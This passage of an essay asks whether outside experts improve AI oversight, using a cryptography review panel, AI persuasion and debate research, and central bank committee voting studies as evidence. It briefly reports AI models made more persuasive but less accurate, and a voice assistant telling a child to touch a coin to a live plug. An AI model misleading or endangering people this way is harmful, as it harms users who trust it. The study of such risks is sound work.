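Another security specialist, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, separately reached a similar view. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) wrote that cryptographers should reassess the standards' key strengths but that users should do nothing for now. Ryan thought people were more likely to expose their data by making a mistake while changing keys in a hurry. Someone who knows only the mathematics would probably not think of that risk.

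The panel was less detached than its members' employers suggest. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design both standards, and he and another member, Chris Peikert, co-wrote the 2010 paper that introduced one of the problems Anthropic attacked. Like grant reviewers at the National Institutes of Health, these members are probably better informed about the work and more inclined to favour it. CIRG also used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate its cost, but did not say which ones. If they were Claude models, the panel and Anthropic could have made the same mistake.

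CIRG had to take Anthropic's word on one point, that the company had found no better attacks on unstructured lattices. CIRG counted this as part of the "meaningful evidence" in the lattices' favour. But a failed search is reassuring only if it was thorough, so CIRG asked AI laboratories to disclose in future what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. An experienced code-breaker knows to ask for these details, which a company that publishes only its successes would leave out.

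The panel also had little control over what it reviewed. Anthropic sent the lattice results to several panel members on 16 November. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the US government. Anthropic (2026) said in the joint statement that these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. CIRG's assessment may be independent, but it covers only the lattice results, which Anthropic selected.

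An Anthropic employee, Steve Weis, announced the group. Weis said it was independent of the company, according to Otto's earlier report, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. The report also notes that CIRG had not explained how it chose incidents to review or whether it had any formal authority. Its members serve in a personal capacity and keep their other jobs, so they are freer to disagree with an AI company than a cryptographer on its staff would be. The case therefore supports consulting outside specialists more than it supports hiring them.

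### Experiments on people

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) is the best-known argument for bringing social scientists into AI safety. Geoffrey Irving, a machine-learning researcher who later became chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, and Amanda Askell, who had trained as a philosopher, were both at OpenAI when they published it. The paper starts from the idea of teaching an AI system human values by asking people many questions about which actions are better. This only works if people answer well, and they are often biased, ignorant of the subject or short of time.

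One proposed remedy was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, one system recommends a holiday in Bali, and the other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The first replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of the passport, but can follow the argument about it.

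Irving and Askell suspected that debate would amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A careful judge would reach better answers than they could alone, but a judge with strong prejudices might reward whichever side flattered those prejudices. If so, debate would work only for judges above some threshold of ability. No test of the AI systems could show where that threshold lies, or whether most people are above it.

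They therefore proposed experiments in which people would play both the AI systems and the judge. Researchers could then study debates about difficult moral and practical questions years before machines could debate them. Irving and Askell argued that these experiments needed people who knew how to design rigorous studies of human reasoning, and that a background in machine learning was not enough. Chatbots can now argue fluently about almost anything, so human stand-ins are less necessary, but finding out whether people judge the arguments well still requires studying people.

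The AI Security Institute has since studied a related problem, how far AI can change what people believe. Its staff and university researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). They measured how far 19 models moved people's views on 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.

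Hackenburg and colleagues found that training after a model's initial training, and the instructions developers gave it, affected its persuasiveness more than its size or its tailoring of arguments to each person. Many people had feared that size and tailoring would make AI dangerously persuasive. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the instructions up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

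An overseer could not have learned this by testing only the models, because persuasion is a change in the person. The finding also affects which models deserve attention, since a body that ranked models by size would overlook a small one retrained to persuade. The main weakness is that the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot as part of a study. Voters who can end the conversation whenever they like would probably be harder to persuade.

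### Answering a question and choosing it

Even with these contributions, specialists may not make oversight more independent. Expertise in their own field is enough to answer a question they are given, but to choose the question they need enough influence to decide what the organisation studies, and perhaps to say that it has been studying the wrong thing. If machine-learning staff set every question, the specialists can correct mistakes within the agenda but can't add the dangers it leaves out.

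Irving and Askell's proposal fits this description quite closely. They wanted experiments "motivated by ML algorithms", and they said in the announcement that accompanied the paper that OpenAI was hiring full-time social science researchers to "push these experiments forward". The recruits would have had plenty of freedom to design the experiments but very little say in whether debate was worth studying. Even so, they could have reached independent answers, and a psychologist who showed that most people are poor judges of debates could have ended the whole line of research.

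The laboratory trial is harder to classify. The risk that chatbots might help novices make biological weapons was already a prominent concern among AI companies and governments, so the biologists did not choose which danger to study. But they changed the question by measuring success at the bench rather than scores on a test. The persuasion study is even harder to classify. One of its senior researchers, Christopher Summerfield, was a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford who had also worked at Google DeepMind, and it is unclear from the published paper whether the idea came from his academic work or his time at DeepMind.

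Developmental psychologists, for example, start from a different question. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that AI companies test their systems as though every user were a typical adult. A red team, a group that tries to make a system misbehave, consists mostly of adult technical staff. They can recognise a manipulative message that a child would take for friendly conversation, so they may never notice that it could harm anyone.

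Williams and Scurrell propose testing for five things that change over a lifetime:

- how well users understand what the system is
- how easily they can stop using it
- whether they are still learning the skills they hand over to it
- how much damage they could do by acting on its mistakes
- how likely it is to replace their contact with other people

On this view, the same wrong answer poses a different hazard for a 10-year-old, who can't commit anyone's money, than for a 40-year-old who approves payments. Risk factors are most concentrated among people over 65, for whom four of the five are elevated. Some of these harms build up over months, so a test that scores one reply at a time would miss a chatbot that gradually replaced a teenager's friends.

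This would change the agenda, but it has not been tested. Williams and Scurrell collected examples of harm from published reports and did not compare an ordinary red team with one that included developmental psychologists, so nobody knows how many extra faults such a team would find. Some of their examples also needed no specialist to spot. A voice assistant told a 10-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, which is dangerous advice for a user of any age.

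### What job adverts and biographies reveal

The AI Security Institute's adverts give some support to the sceptic. The institute's *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* lists machine learning first among useful backgrounds, followed by the life sciences, chemistry and biosecurity. Most of the eight kinds of work it describes involve building tests, studying models or passing on the results. One is threat modelling, or working out who might cause harm and how. This comes closest to choosing the question, because it determines which tests are worth running. The advert does not specify whether biologists or machine-learning researchers lead the threat modelling.

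The cyber team appears more open, as the institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* asks for cybersecurity experts and software engineers without mentioning a background in machine learning. Recruits might build simulated networks for models to attack, test models before release, or check whether a model has cheated. Whoever builds a simulated network decides how well defended it is, which partly determines how dangerous a model will look. In both adverts, the institute justifies the salary by saying that the role needs deep expertise in frontier AI, but the wording is identical, so it may be standard text for approving higher pay.

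The hiring process could narrow the pool of specialists further. According to the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, applicants for technical roles face one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test. The institute says it adapts the process to each role and candidate. Without that flexibility, a coding test would put a good bacteriologist who had never needed to program at a disadvantage against a mediocre one who had.

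Job adverts show whom an employer hopes to attract and what work it expects them to do, but not who later proposes studies or whose objections stop one. A biologist hired to model threats might spend two years filling in a template, while one hired to write test questions might end up redesigning the whole programme.

Biographies are a slightly better guide to whether specialists already belong to the AI safety community. Most of the researchers behind the laboratory trial worked at Active Site, the organisation that ran it, but one of the two senior authors, Luca Righetti, was at METR. The trial's advisory board included experts in virology, biosecurity and national security, as well as representatives of two funders, one of them an industry body set up by AI developers. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. The trial did not find that AI gave novices a large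 advantage, so these connections did not stop the researchers from publishing a result that many in the community would not have predicted.

Judging by their listed affiliations, CIRG's members look much further from that community. But such lists leave out past employers, consultancies, research grants and friendships, and professional biographies seldom mention ties to effective altruism. A virologist who joined an oversight body because they already feared AI would count as an outside recruit by training. They might know exactly where a novice would ruin a cell culture but still be unlikely to ask whether the body was focusing on the right danger.

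## Do outside experts improve central bank decisions?

AI oversight bodies don't publish each staff member's assessment of a model, so nobody else can check whether outside recruits judged it differently, or better. The nearest available evidence comes from interest-rate committees. Several central banks include outsiders on these committees, and the Bank of England publishes every member's vote. Economists who have studied those votes mostly agree that outsiders vote differently from insiders, but disagree about whether they vote better. Since nearly all the outsiders were also economists, the votes are weak evidence about recruiting from another profession.

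### How the committee works

Until 1997 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, set interest rates. The government then gave the job to a Monetary Policy Committee at the Bank of England, with an inflation target that has been 2% since 2004. Most of the studies cover the committee's first ten to twelve years, when it met every month and had nine members. The five internal members were the governor, two deputy governors, the chief economist and the executive director for markets, all of whom helped run the Bank. The Chancellor appointed the four external members, most of them part-time, for renewable three-year terms. The Bank said it wanted "thinking and expertise in addition to that gained inside the Bank of England".

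All nine members received the same staff briefings. They discussed the economy on a Wednesday, and the next day each member summed up and could say which way they were leaning. The governor spoke last and proposed a rate that a majority seemed likely to accept. Each member then voted, and two weeks later the Bank published the votes by name. Because members voted after hearing one another's arguments, the record doesn't show what they thought beforehand.

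Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014), in *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*, report that even after discussion, at least one member voted against the majority at 64% of the 142 meetings between June 1997 and March 2009. Votes of 5–4 and 6–3 were not unusual. They argue that a vote is worth more than a seat on an advisory panel, because some of what members believe never becomes part of the group's shared view.

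### Who dissented

Harris and Spencer (2008), in *Decade of Dissent*, counted 153 dissents among the 1,057 votes cast up to May 2007.

| Members | Votes cast | Dissents for a lower rate | Dissents for a higher rate | Share of votes that were dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 591 | 10 | 41 | 8.6% |
| External | 466 | 73 | 29 | 21.9% |

External members dissented about two and a half times as often as internal members, usually for lower rates. But four of the 14 externals (DeAnne Julius, Sushil Wadhwani, Stephen Nickell and Christopher Allsopp) cast 51 of the 73 dissents for lower rates, and six others dissented more often for higher rates than for lower ones. A member who dissented one month was also 26 to 39 percentage points more likely to dissent in the same direction the next month, so the 73 dissents amount to far fewer than 73 independent observations.

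Frequent dissent can come from good information or from poor judgement. Gerlach-Kristen (2009), in *Outsiders at the Bank of England's MPC*, found some evidence of good information, because externals' dissents, unlike internals', helped to forecast later changes in interest rates. If two externals vote for a cut in March and the committee cuts in May, they may have noticed a slowdown first, or they may have persuaded their colleagues. Either would be useful if the cut was right, but the committee's later vote can't prove that it was. Gerlach-Kristen also found that a model in which externals fear recessions more than internals do, and are less sure of the right rate, reproduces the votes well, so externals could have voted as they did without any extra information.

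### The first year

In *Delayed Doves*, Hansen and McMahon (2008) studied 25 members over 122 meetings, comparing people who voted at the same meeting and adjusting for age, education and earlier career. Externals voted on average for the same rates as internals in their first 12 months, and for rates about 0.06 percentage points lower after that. Members usually choose between rates 0.25 points apart, so this gap is equivalent to voting one step lower at about one meeting in four. Internals' votes did not change noticeably with experience.

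Hansen and McMahon tested the votes against a model in which all members want to hit the inflation target, hear each other's views and learn from the evidence. In this model, members who agree at the start never drift apart, because they all see the same new evidence. An unsure newcomer would give their own view less weight but would not later develop a consistent lean, so a year of deference followed by growing confidence would not explain the votes. Hansen and McMahon concluded that at least one of the groups was not voting as the government would want, but they could not tell from the data which one. The externals may have grown too relaxed about inflation, or the internals may have been too rigid.

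The same two economists later found another problem with the deference explanation. New externals matched internals only on average. When economists in the City of London, Britain's financial centre, gave the higher of two likely rates a 30% chance, a new internal had about a 3% chance of voting for it and a new external 15%. When they gave it a 70% chance, the figures were 94% and 83%. New externals were therefore already going against the prevailing view more often than internals, but they did so in both directions, so the differences cancelled out.

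### Independent information, or a show of it

Those figures come from *What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee?* (Hansen and McMahon, 2010), which covers 1,246 votes at 142 meetings. Before each meeting, the news agency Reuters asked 30 to 50 City economists how likely various rate decisions were. Hansen and McMahon used the answers, after some statistical cleaning, to measure the conventional wisdom. A member should vote with the conventional wisdom unless they have information the market lacks, in which case they will sometimes vote against it.

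By this test, externals had considerably more private information. The estimated error in their private reading of the economy was 1.03, compared with 1.72 for internals. A smaller error means that members rely more on their own reading and less on the market's. Hansen and McMahon stress that the externals' information was different, not necessarily greater or better. City economists read the Bank's forecasts, and many used to work in central banks, so much of what the internals knew was probably already conventional wisdom.

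An external who wanted a second term also had a reason to look original, because the government appoints externals for their fresh thinking. This could be tested because externals had little hope of reappointment for three years. In January 2000 one external, Willem Buiter, published a letter urging the chancellor not to reappoint any of them. The chancellor reappointed nobody from the original group, and the period ended when Nickell received a second term in February 2003. New externals voted much closer to the market during those years. Their estimated error was 2.70, compared with 0.88 for new externals at other times, and new internals showed no similar change.

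That suggests some of the externals' apparent independence was for show, but the evidence is thin. Only eight externals voted in the period when reappointment seemed unlikely, and most of them were new for only part of it. The difference between the periods is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, though it is significant at 5% with another measure of the conventional wisdom. In their 2008 paper, Hansen and McMahon found no sign that career motives affected votes. Both findings can be true, because the earlier tests measured whether members voted for higher or lower rates on average, and someone who exaggerates their independence votes above the consensus in some months and below it in others.

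Professors seemed less prone to this than other externals. Their estimated error stayed near 1 throughout their time on the committee, while the non-academics' error rose from 1.18 in the first year to 1.75 later, perhaps because they exaggerated at first. Hansen and McMahon suggest that professors care less about a second term because they want to return to research, and that the government could limit externals to one term. An AI oversight body that hires people on short contracts to "challenge" the machine-learning team may create the same temptation to exaggerate. If managers prefer agreement, the people they hire will be tempted to agree instead.

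### Who judges the economy more accurately?

A member can be independent and usually wrong. In the 2014 paper, Hansen and colleagues tried to estimate how accurate each group was, using the same 142 meetings. Their model works as follows:

1. At each meeting, members choose between a higher and a lower rate. One of them is right for the economy, but nobody knows which.
2. All members start with the same probability, q, that the higher rate is right. It reflects public information and what members have told each other. Hansen and colleagues estimate it from the Reuters survey and the prices of interest-rate options.
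3. Each member also makes a private assessment, s. This equals 1 if the higher rate is right and 0 if the lower rate is right, plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The smaller σ is, the more accurate the member.
4. Members differ in how bad they think each mistake would be. Their attitude is a number θ between 0 and 1. At 0.5, setting rates too low is as bad as setting them too high. Above 0.5, setting them too low is worse, so the member leans towards higher rates.
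5. The member combines q and s using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, and picks the rate with the smaller expected cost.

The result is a simple cut-off. The member votes for the higher rate if s is at least

½ − σ² × [ln(θ / (1 − θ)) + ln(q / (1 − q))]

If q and θ are both 0.5, the logarithms are zero and the member votes for the higher rate whenever s is at least 0.5. A member whose σ is 0.39 is then right 90% of the time, and one whose σ is 0.54 is right 82% of the time. The cut-off falls as public evidence for the higher rate builds up, and it falls fastest for members with a large σ, because they have less reason to trust their own assessment.

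Nobody observes which interest rate was right, so Hansen and colleagues infer it from the votes. A committee member who leans towards higher rates will vote for them more often whichever rate is right. An accurate member will vote for the higher rate more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The researchers estimate the combination of accuracy, leaning and hidden states of the economy that best explains all the votes together.

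Internal members came out as more accurate than external members, with a σ of 0.39 compared with 0.54. The 95% range for this gap runs from 0.02 to 0.30, so the gap could be tiny. Internal members leaned towards higher rates (a θ of 0.65) and external members towards lower ones (0.34). If members voted tactically, considering only the cases in which their own vote would decide the outcome, these leanings almost disappear but the accuracy gap stays the same.

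Hansen and colleagues then simulated committees made up entirely of one group and found that most of the benefit of adding internals comes from the first five. The published estimates can also be put into the voting rule for a mixed committee. The table assumes that the two rates are equally likely to be right and the majority decides.

| Committee | Wrong decisions per 100 meetings |
|---|---|
| One external | 19 |
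| One internal | 11 |
| Nine externals | 4.1 |
| Five internals | 1.4 |
| Five internals and four externals | 0.4 |
| Nine internals | 0.3 |

Hansen and colleagues conclude that a fairly small committee of well-informed internals does very well and that the case for externals "needs more careful thinking". The table supports the first point, since four extra members of either kind prevent only about one mistake in 100 meetings. But it also suggests that adding externals helps almost as much as adding internals, even though an external is much less accurate than an internal. Internals err mostly when the lower rate is right and externals mostly when the higher rate is right, so each group offsets the other's bias.

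### Can both results be true?

The 2010 paper seems to show that external members have better private information, while the 2014 paper seems to show that they have worse. Two of the later paper's three authors wrote the earlier one, but they do not discuss the contradiction. The results most likely differ because the papers measure different things.

Under the 2010 method, a member who voted by tossing a coin would appear to have very precise private information, because their votes would not depend on what the market expects. Under the 2014 method, the same member would appear to have none, because they would vote for the higher rate just as often when it is wrong as when it is right. Real externals don't vote at random, but their votes could contain both more original information and more noise than internals' votes, which would make them look well informed in the 2010 paper and less accurate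 in the 2014 one.

The 2014 model also assumes that members' private errors are independent, which matters a great deal for mixed panels. The five internals run the same institution and rely on the same staff, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If they shared a mistaken view, they would vote together, and because they were the majority, the model could treat their mistake as the true state of the economy. It would then count an external who was right to disagree as inaccurate. The starting probability q probably accounts for views that the internals share with the market, but not for views that only the internals hold.

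Correlated errors would also make a sixth or seventh internal less valuable than the simulations suggest, and perhaps an external more valuable. The accuracy gap may still be real, since externals were mostly part-time and had few staff, while internals directed much of the Bank's research. Confirming it would require data on what later happened to the economy, but the model uses only votes and market expectations.

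The model also doesn't measure what externals contribute to the discussion. Hansen and colleagues point out that removing externals from the simulated committee takes away their votes but not any influence their arguments had on the other members. They also accept that externals might know more than internals about some aspects of the economy, which a single measure of accuracy can't show.

### Same profession, different job

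Charles Bean and Stephen Nickell were both economics professors at the London School of Economics before joining the committee in 2000. Bean joined as the Bank's chief economist, an internal post, and Nickell as an external member. In Harris and Spencer's data, Bean dissented in four of 81 votes and Nickell in 17 of 73. Because both were economists, a difference in profession can't explain this gap, though many other things could.

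Larger comparisons also suggest that the job matters more than the background. Six of the 13 internals had not worked at the Bank before joining the committee, and Hansen and McMahon (2010) found no significant difference between them and the internals who had. Either becoming an executive makes newcomers vote like their colleagues, or the Bank's executive posts go to people who already think like central bankers. Both possibilities are a concern for AI oversight bodies, because most of their outside recruits, such as virologists at the AI Security Institute, are full-time employees like Bean rather than external members like Nickell.

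Professional background itself explains very little. Hansen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy or leaning when they divided the members by whether they had worked in the private sector or in academia, whether they had a PhD, and whether they were over 49 when they joined. With only 27 members, the study could easily have missed moderate differences, and the 2010 paper did find that experienced academic externals differed from the market view more than non-academic ones.

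Harris and Spencer recorded how many years each member had spent in academia, the Bank, finance, government, industry and non-governmental organisations, then tested whether this predicted their dissents. Some effects were statistically significant, but all were negligible in size and several were the opposite of what was expected. For example, more years in industry were associated with dissents for higher rates, although businesses usually want cheaper borrowing. By most measures, a model that ignored careers and gave each member their own voting tendency fitted the votes best.

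The studies don't test whether panel members' professions matter, because they compare economists who work for the Bank with economists who don't. The Bank described every member as having "expertise in the field of economics and monetary policy", and nearly all the externals were professional economists, whether they came from universities, banks or business groups. An equivalent AI panel would consist of machine-learning researchers from the AI Security Institute and machine-learning professors who came in once a month.

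The clearest exception was Richard Lambert, a journalist who had edited the Financial Times. He voted with the majority all 34 times, but a single case can't show whether he deferred to his colleagues or agreed with them. Australia's central bank offers a better test of outsiders from other fields, because business people long outnumbered economists on its board.

One member did report a difference that may have come from professional experience. Sushil Wadhwani, an economist who had worked in financial markets, was an external member from 1999 to 2002. He said in 2010 that the Bank's lack of interest in those markets had surprised him. The International Monetary Fund's evaluators found the same gap in the Fund's work before the 2007 crisis. But Wadhwani made his comment after the crisis, when the gap was easier to see.

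### A shared forecast

Outsiders can also make the same mistakes as insiders because they start from the same forecasts. Besley, Meads and Surico (2007), in *Insiders versus Outsiders in Monetary Policy-Making*, examined 971 votes by 19 members with at least two years' experience and estimated how strongly each member's preferred interest rate responded to the Bank of England's forecasts of inflation and output. Insiders and outsiders did not differ significantly in this response, and nor, with minor exceptions, did members with and without a background in academia or the Treasury. Members did differ in the level of interest rates they favoured and in how slowly they changed their minds.

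Besley was an external member at the time and used the Bank's confidential output forecasts, which most researchers can't see. The result fits what Hansen and McMahon found about externals straying from the market, because members can react to a forecast in the same way on average and still disagree in a given month. But if the forecast is wrong, members who all respond to it will tend to be wrong together. David Blanchflower, another external, alleged in 2010 that the governor controlled the hiring and firing of the forecasters and that they had to produce results consistent with the governor's views. If outside recruits at an AI oversight body all read the same test report from the machine-learning team, their errors could be correlated in the same way, even if they trained in different fields.

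In 2021 the Bank of England, like other central banks, wrongly expected the rise in inflation to be temporary. British inflation exceeded 11% in October 2022. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Reforms needed to improve the Bank of England's performance and accountability* (2023) lists "a perceived lack of intellectual diversity" at the Bank and other central banks among the possible reasons for the error, because it led to too little challenge to models and forecasts. The committee recommended that the Bank encourage more diverse views and change how it hires and appoints people, especially to the Monetary Policy Committee.

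The peers are right to word their claim cautiously. Central banks with and without external members made the same mistake, and much of the later inflation came from the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, which few economists of any school had predicted. The Bank already had four externals. In November 2021, when the committee voted 7–2 to leave rates at 0.1%, the two who wanted a rise were an internal, Dave Ramsden, and an external, Michael Saunders. In December, another external, Silvana Tenreyro, cast the only vote against the rise. So one external gave an early warning and another voted for further delay. This is compatible with the peers' complaint, since all three dissenters were economists, but it doesn't show that people from other fields would have done better.

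### Backgrounds in other countries

Comparing countries covers a wider range of careers but gives weaker evidence about cause and effect. Farvaque, Stanek and Vigeant (2013), in *On the Performance of Monetary Policy Committees*, collected data on the careers of 194 people who set interest rates at nine major central banks between 1999 and 2010. They scored each bank by how close it came to the steadiest combinations of inflation and economic growth that any of the nine achieved. Banks scored better when more of their committee members came from academia, central banking or finance.

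This supports expertise more than variety, because all three groups clearly know the subject. But finance specialists showed no special advantage during the financial crisis, when their experience should have been most useful. Larger committees did better except in the crisis, which fits poorly with the finding that the benefits fade after five members. However, Farvaque and colleagues cite another cross-country study in which inflation was less stable under committees of fewer than five, and having more than five members brought no further benefit. With only nine central banks, the effect of a committee's members is also hard to separate from other differences between countries. For example, a government that appoints professors may also run steadier budgets.

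Other studies have compared the policy preferences of people with different backgrounds. A 2007 study of mostly European countries by Göhlmann and Vaubel found that former central bank staff preferred significantly lower inflation than former politicians did, as reviewed in Masciandaro, Profeta and Romelli (2023), in *Women and Governance*. Using their own data on 90 countries, Masciandaro and colleagues found that committees with more women set higher interest rates at the same level of inflation. Both results suggest that the choice of members affects policy, but neither shows which members are more often right. Former central bankers may prefer lower inflation and still misjudge the economy as often as former politicians do.

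Central bankers' life experience may matter as well as their training. Madeira (2026), in *How does life experience of central bank leaders affect monetary policy?*, gathered biographies of more than 3,000 central bank leaders in over 200 countries. For each leader, Madeira calculated the inflation forecast they would make based only on the inflation they had experienced since age 18. When the central bank head's experience-based forecast was one percentage point higher, interest rates were about 0.3 points higher, after adjusting for recent inflation, growth, the previous interest rate, and lasting differences between countries and periods.

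The effect was smaller in rich countries, which may be one reason why dividing the Bank of England's members by age showed no effect. An economist and an engineer who grew up in the same country at the same time remember the same inflation, so they can still share errors that a list of professions would not reveal. Formal training has also become more alike. Madeira found that the share of central bank leaders with a PhD rose from about 20% in the early 1970s to 40% or more in recent years. If experience works in a similar way in AI oversight, a nuclear engineer who has dealt with a serious accident may judge a safeguard differently from one who has not, even if they have the same degree and job title.

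## When do outside members go along with the insiders?

Unlike the Bank of England, the Reserve Bank of Australia long had more business people than economists among its external members. Until 2025 it set interest rates through a board of nine: the Governor, the Deputy Governor, the head of the Treasury and six external members chosen by the government. The later external members also included people from academia, public policy and charities. Gai (2023), in *The Governance of Monetary Policy*, describes a tendency to appoint "captains of society" with little regard for expertise in macroeconomics or finance.

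### A decade without overruling the executive

External members held two-thirds of the seats on the Reserve Bank of Australia's board, but they do not seem to have used their majority. *An RBA fit for the future* (2023), the report of an independent panel appointed by the government, found that the board had not voted against a recommendation from the bank's executives in at least ten years, or about 110 meetings. Current and former members told the panel that they gave up-to-date feedback on the economy, offered an informed second opinion, or applied a "pub test" of how the public might react to a decision. Members can do all of this without questioning the economic analysis behind the recommendation.

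The panel praised the external members as outstanding leaders in their own fields, but thought they had too little expertise, time and information to challenge the executives. They knew less economics than their counterparts in Britain, the United States, Norway and New Zealand. They worked a day or two a month, while external members at the Bank of England worked about three days a week. They received their papers on a Friday for a meeting the following Tuesday, which lasted a little under four hours. From 2016 to 2019, when inflation was below target, those papers described the economy but generally did not present alternatives to the recommended rate. Most external members had no access to staff below the rank of assistant governor.

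The executives also made some decisions without the board. During the pandemic the bank had promised to hold the yield on certain government bonds near a target. According to the panel, the executives did not consult the board before extending the target in September 2020 or before they stopped defending it in October 2021. In November 2020 the board approved a programme of bond purchases without receiving or asking for a detailed analysis of its costs and benefits, though a specialist would probably have known to ask for one.

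Philip Lowe, then the Governor, rejected this picture. *Lowe rebuts panel’s ‘meek’ portrayal of board, addresses his future* (Garaca Djurdjevic, 2023) quotes him as saying the panel "did not sit in the boardroom". He said members probed and challenged him, and that he sometimes spoke last. He also doubted a different board would have produced very different results, because most countries had the same inflation problem.

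The panel's statistic is weaker evidence of deference than it looks. The board reached decisions by broad agreement and recorded no votes, so there is no record of members who disagreed. Overruling the Governor and Deputy Governor would have taken five of the other seven members. Even at the Bank of England, where split votes were common in the early years, the majority has outvoted the Governor only "on several occasions", according to Gai. Lowe's board may also have influenced the recommendations in advance, if executives proposed only what they expected members to accept. But the panel documented several decisions that members did not know about and so could not have influenced.

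The panel also heard from people who wanted to keep a board of generalists. They valued challenge from non-experts, as well as business leaders' experience of deciding under uncertainty and early knowledge of economic conditions. The panel recommended keeping a mix of backgrounds but appointing more members with deep formal expertise in economics and finance. In effect, it tried to reduce deference by choosing outsiders whose expertise was closer to the insiders'. An AI oversight body that followed this advice would recruit more machine-learning professors, who might argue with its staff more confidently but make more of the same mistakes as the staff.

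### The new board's split votes

A new Monetary Policy Board took over in March 2025, again with three officials and six external members. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Board Meeting* (2026) for March 2026 list all nine participants. Three of the external members (Ian Harper, Carolyn Hewson and Iain Ross) had sat on the old board, and a fourth, the economist Renée Fry-McKibbin, had been one of the review panel's three members.

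The bank has published the tally of each vote since July 2025, but not how each member voted. The table shows a selection of decisions, and its last column gives the smallest number of external members who could have voted against the Governor.

| Meeting | Decision | Vote | External members opposed to the Governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Hold at 3.85% | 6–3 | At least 1 |
| March 2026 | Raise to 4.10% | 5–4 | At least 2 |
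| May 2026 | Raise to 4.35% | 8–1 | Possibly none |
| August 2026 | Hold at 4.35% | Unanimous | None |
| November 2026 | Raise to 4.85% | 6–3 | At least 1 |

These minimums follow from the size of the board. If the Governor was in the majority in March 2026, only two of the four dissenters could have been the Deputy Governor and the Treasury Secretary, so at least two were external. If the Governor was in the minority, at least three external members were in the majority. The six external members must also have disagreed among themselves in March, since the larger side had only five votes.

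It is unclear which external members dissented, or whether they ever jointly outvoted the officials. After the July 2025 decision, economists writing for Action Forex thought it unlikely that all six external members had voted to hold while the three officials voted for a cut, but the tally is consistent with that split. Kohler argued in 2024, in *Interest rate decisions are being made by dead people walking*, that the public should at least be told when the external members outvoted the executives. The Adviser reports that the panel advised against publishing names because it feared this would discourage frank discussion and expose members to lobbying.

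The minutes do give the dissenters' reasons. In March all nine members agreed that rates would probably have to rise further, but the minority wanted to wait until the effects of a conflict in the Middle East were clearer. In May the lone dissenter thought that demand had been pressing on the economy's capacity somewhat less than the staff believed, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's minutes of that meeting. The dissenter was challenging the underlying analysis, which the panel had found that members of the old board failed to do. But the dissenter could have been the Treasury Secretary, who has separate staff and forecasts. In November the three dissenters said it was too early to judge the full effect of the year's earlier rises, and noted that unemployment had gone up by half a percentage point in six months (EconoTimes' *Australia’s Central Bank Minutes Show 6-3 Split on Rate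 Increase* (2026)).

If outsiders do challenge the insiders more than they used to, the new members could be the reason. The three external members who had not served on the old board could account for all the external dissent in March 2026, so nobody can show that any of the old members has changed. More time and information may also have helped. The panel had recommended fewer but longer meetings, about a day's work a week from each external member, and direct access to staff. The March 2026 meeting took place over two days. Lowe expected closer contact with staff to help more than changing the membership. The Reserve Bank of Australia has been working through 51 recommendations from the panel over the same few years, so it is very hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

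Publishing the tally may have encouraged dissent, because a member who disagrees now changes the public record. The tally is also the only measure of dissent, and no comparable figures exist for the old board, which may have been more divided than the public knew. The new board's decisions may also have been closer. Gai cites an observation by Mervyn King, a former Governor of the Bank of England, that votes naturally split when the economy is hard to read. Australia's experience fits the idea that outsiders speak up when they have the time and information to do so, but it is far from proof.

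### Facts that only one person knows

Experiments can separate causes that occur together on a real board. They also show that a group can fail to use an outsider's knowledge even when nobody defers.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. In some groups, every member read everything about all three candidates, and 83% of these groups chose A. In other groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of A's good points, a different two for each person. The four could have reconstructed the complete description of A by sharing what they had read, but only about 18% of these groups chose A.

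The students had little reason to think any member more expert than the rest. They mostly discussed what they all already knew, and used it to support the preferences they had brought into the room. A simple model that Stasser developed with colleagues explains part of this. If each person who knows a fact has a chance p of mentioning it, and n people know it, the chance that it comes up is

1 − (1 − p)^n

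Suppose p, the chance that a member who knows a fact mentions it, is 0.3. On the panel of six insiders and three outsiders, a fact that all the insiders know has an 88% chance of coming up, compared with 66% for a fact that all three outsiders know and 30% for a fact that only one outsider knows. A lone virologist on a panel of machine-learning researchers is therefore at a disadvantage even before anyone judges their expertise. Recruiting outsiders from three different fields makes their errors less correlated, but it also means that what each of them knows is usually known to no one else on the panel.

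Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies and found that groups with divided information were much less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. This is one of the more dependable results in the psychology of groups, but most of the studies used strangers who met once to discuss an invented problem. Members of an oversight body work together for months and know roughly who knows what. Stewart and Stasser (1995) found that groups discussed more unshared information when the researchers told everyone which member was the expert on which candidate.

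Some information never reaches the meeting. Gai cites evidence that people who expect to work in a group remember less of what they read than people who expect to work alone. Group members can rely on somebody else to have done the reading, and an outside recruit who finds a technical report slow to read has more reason than most to do so.

### How far people move towards an expert

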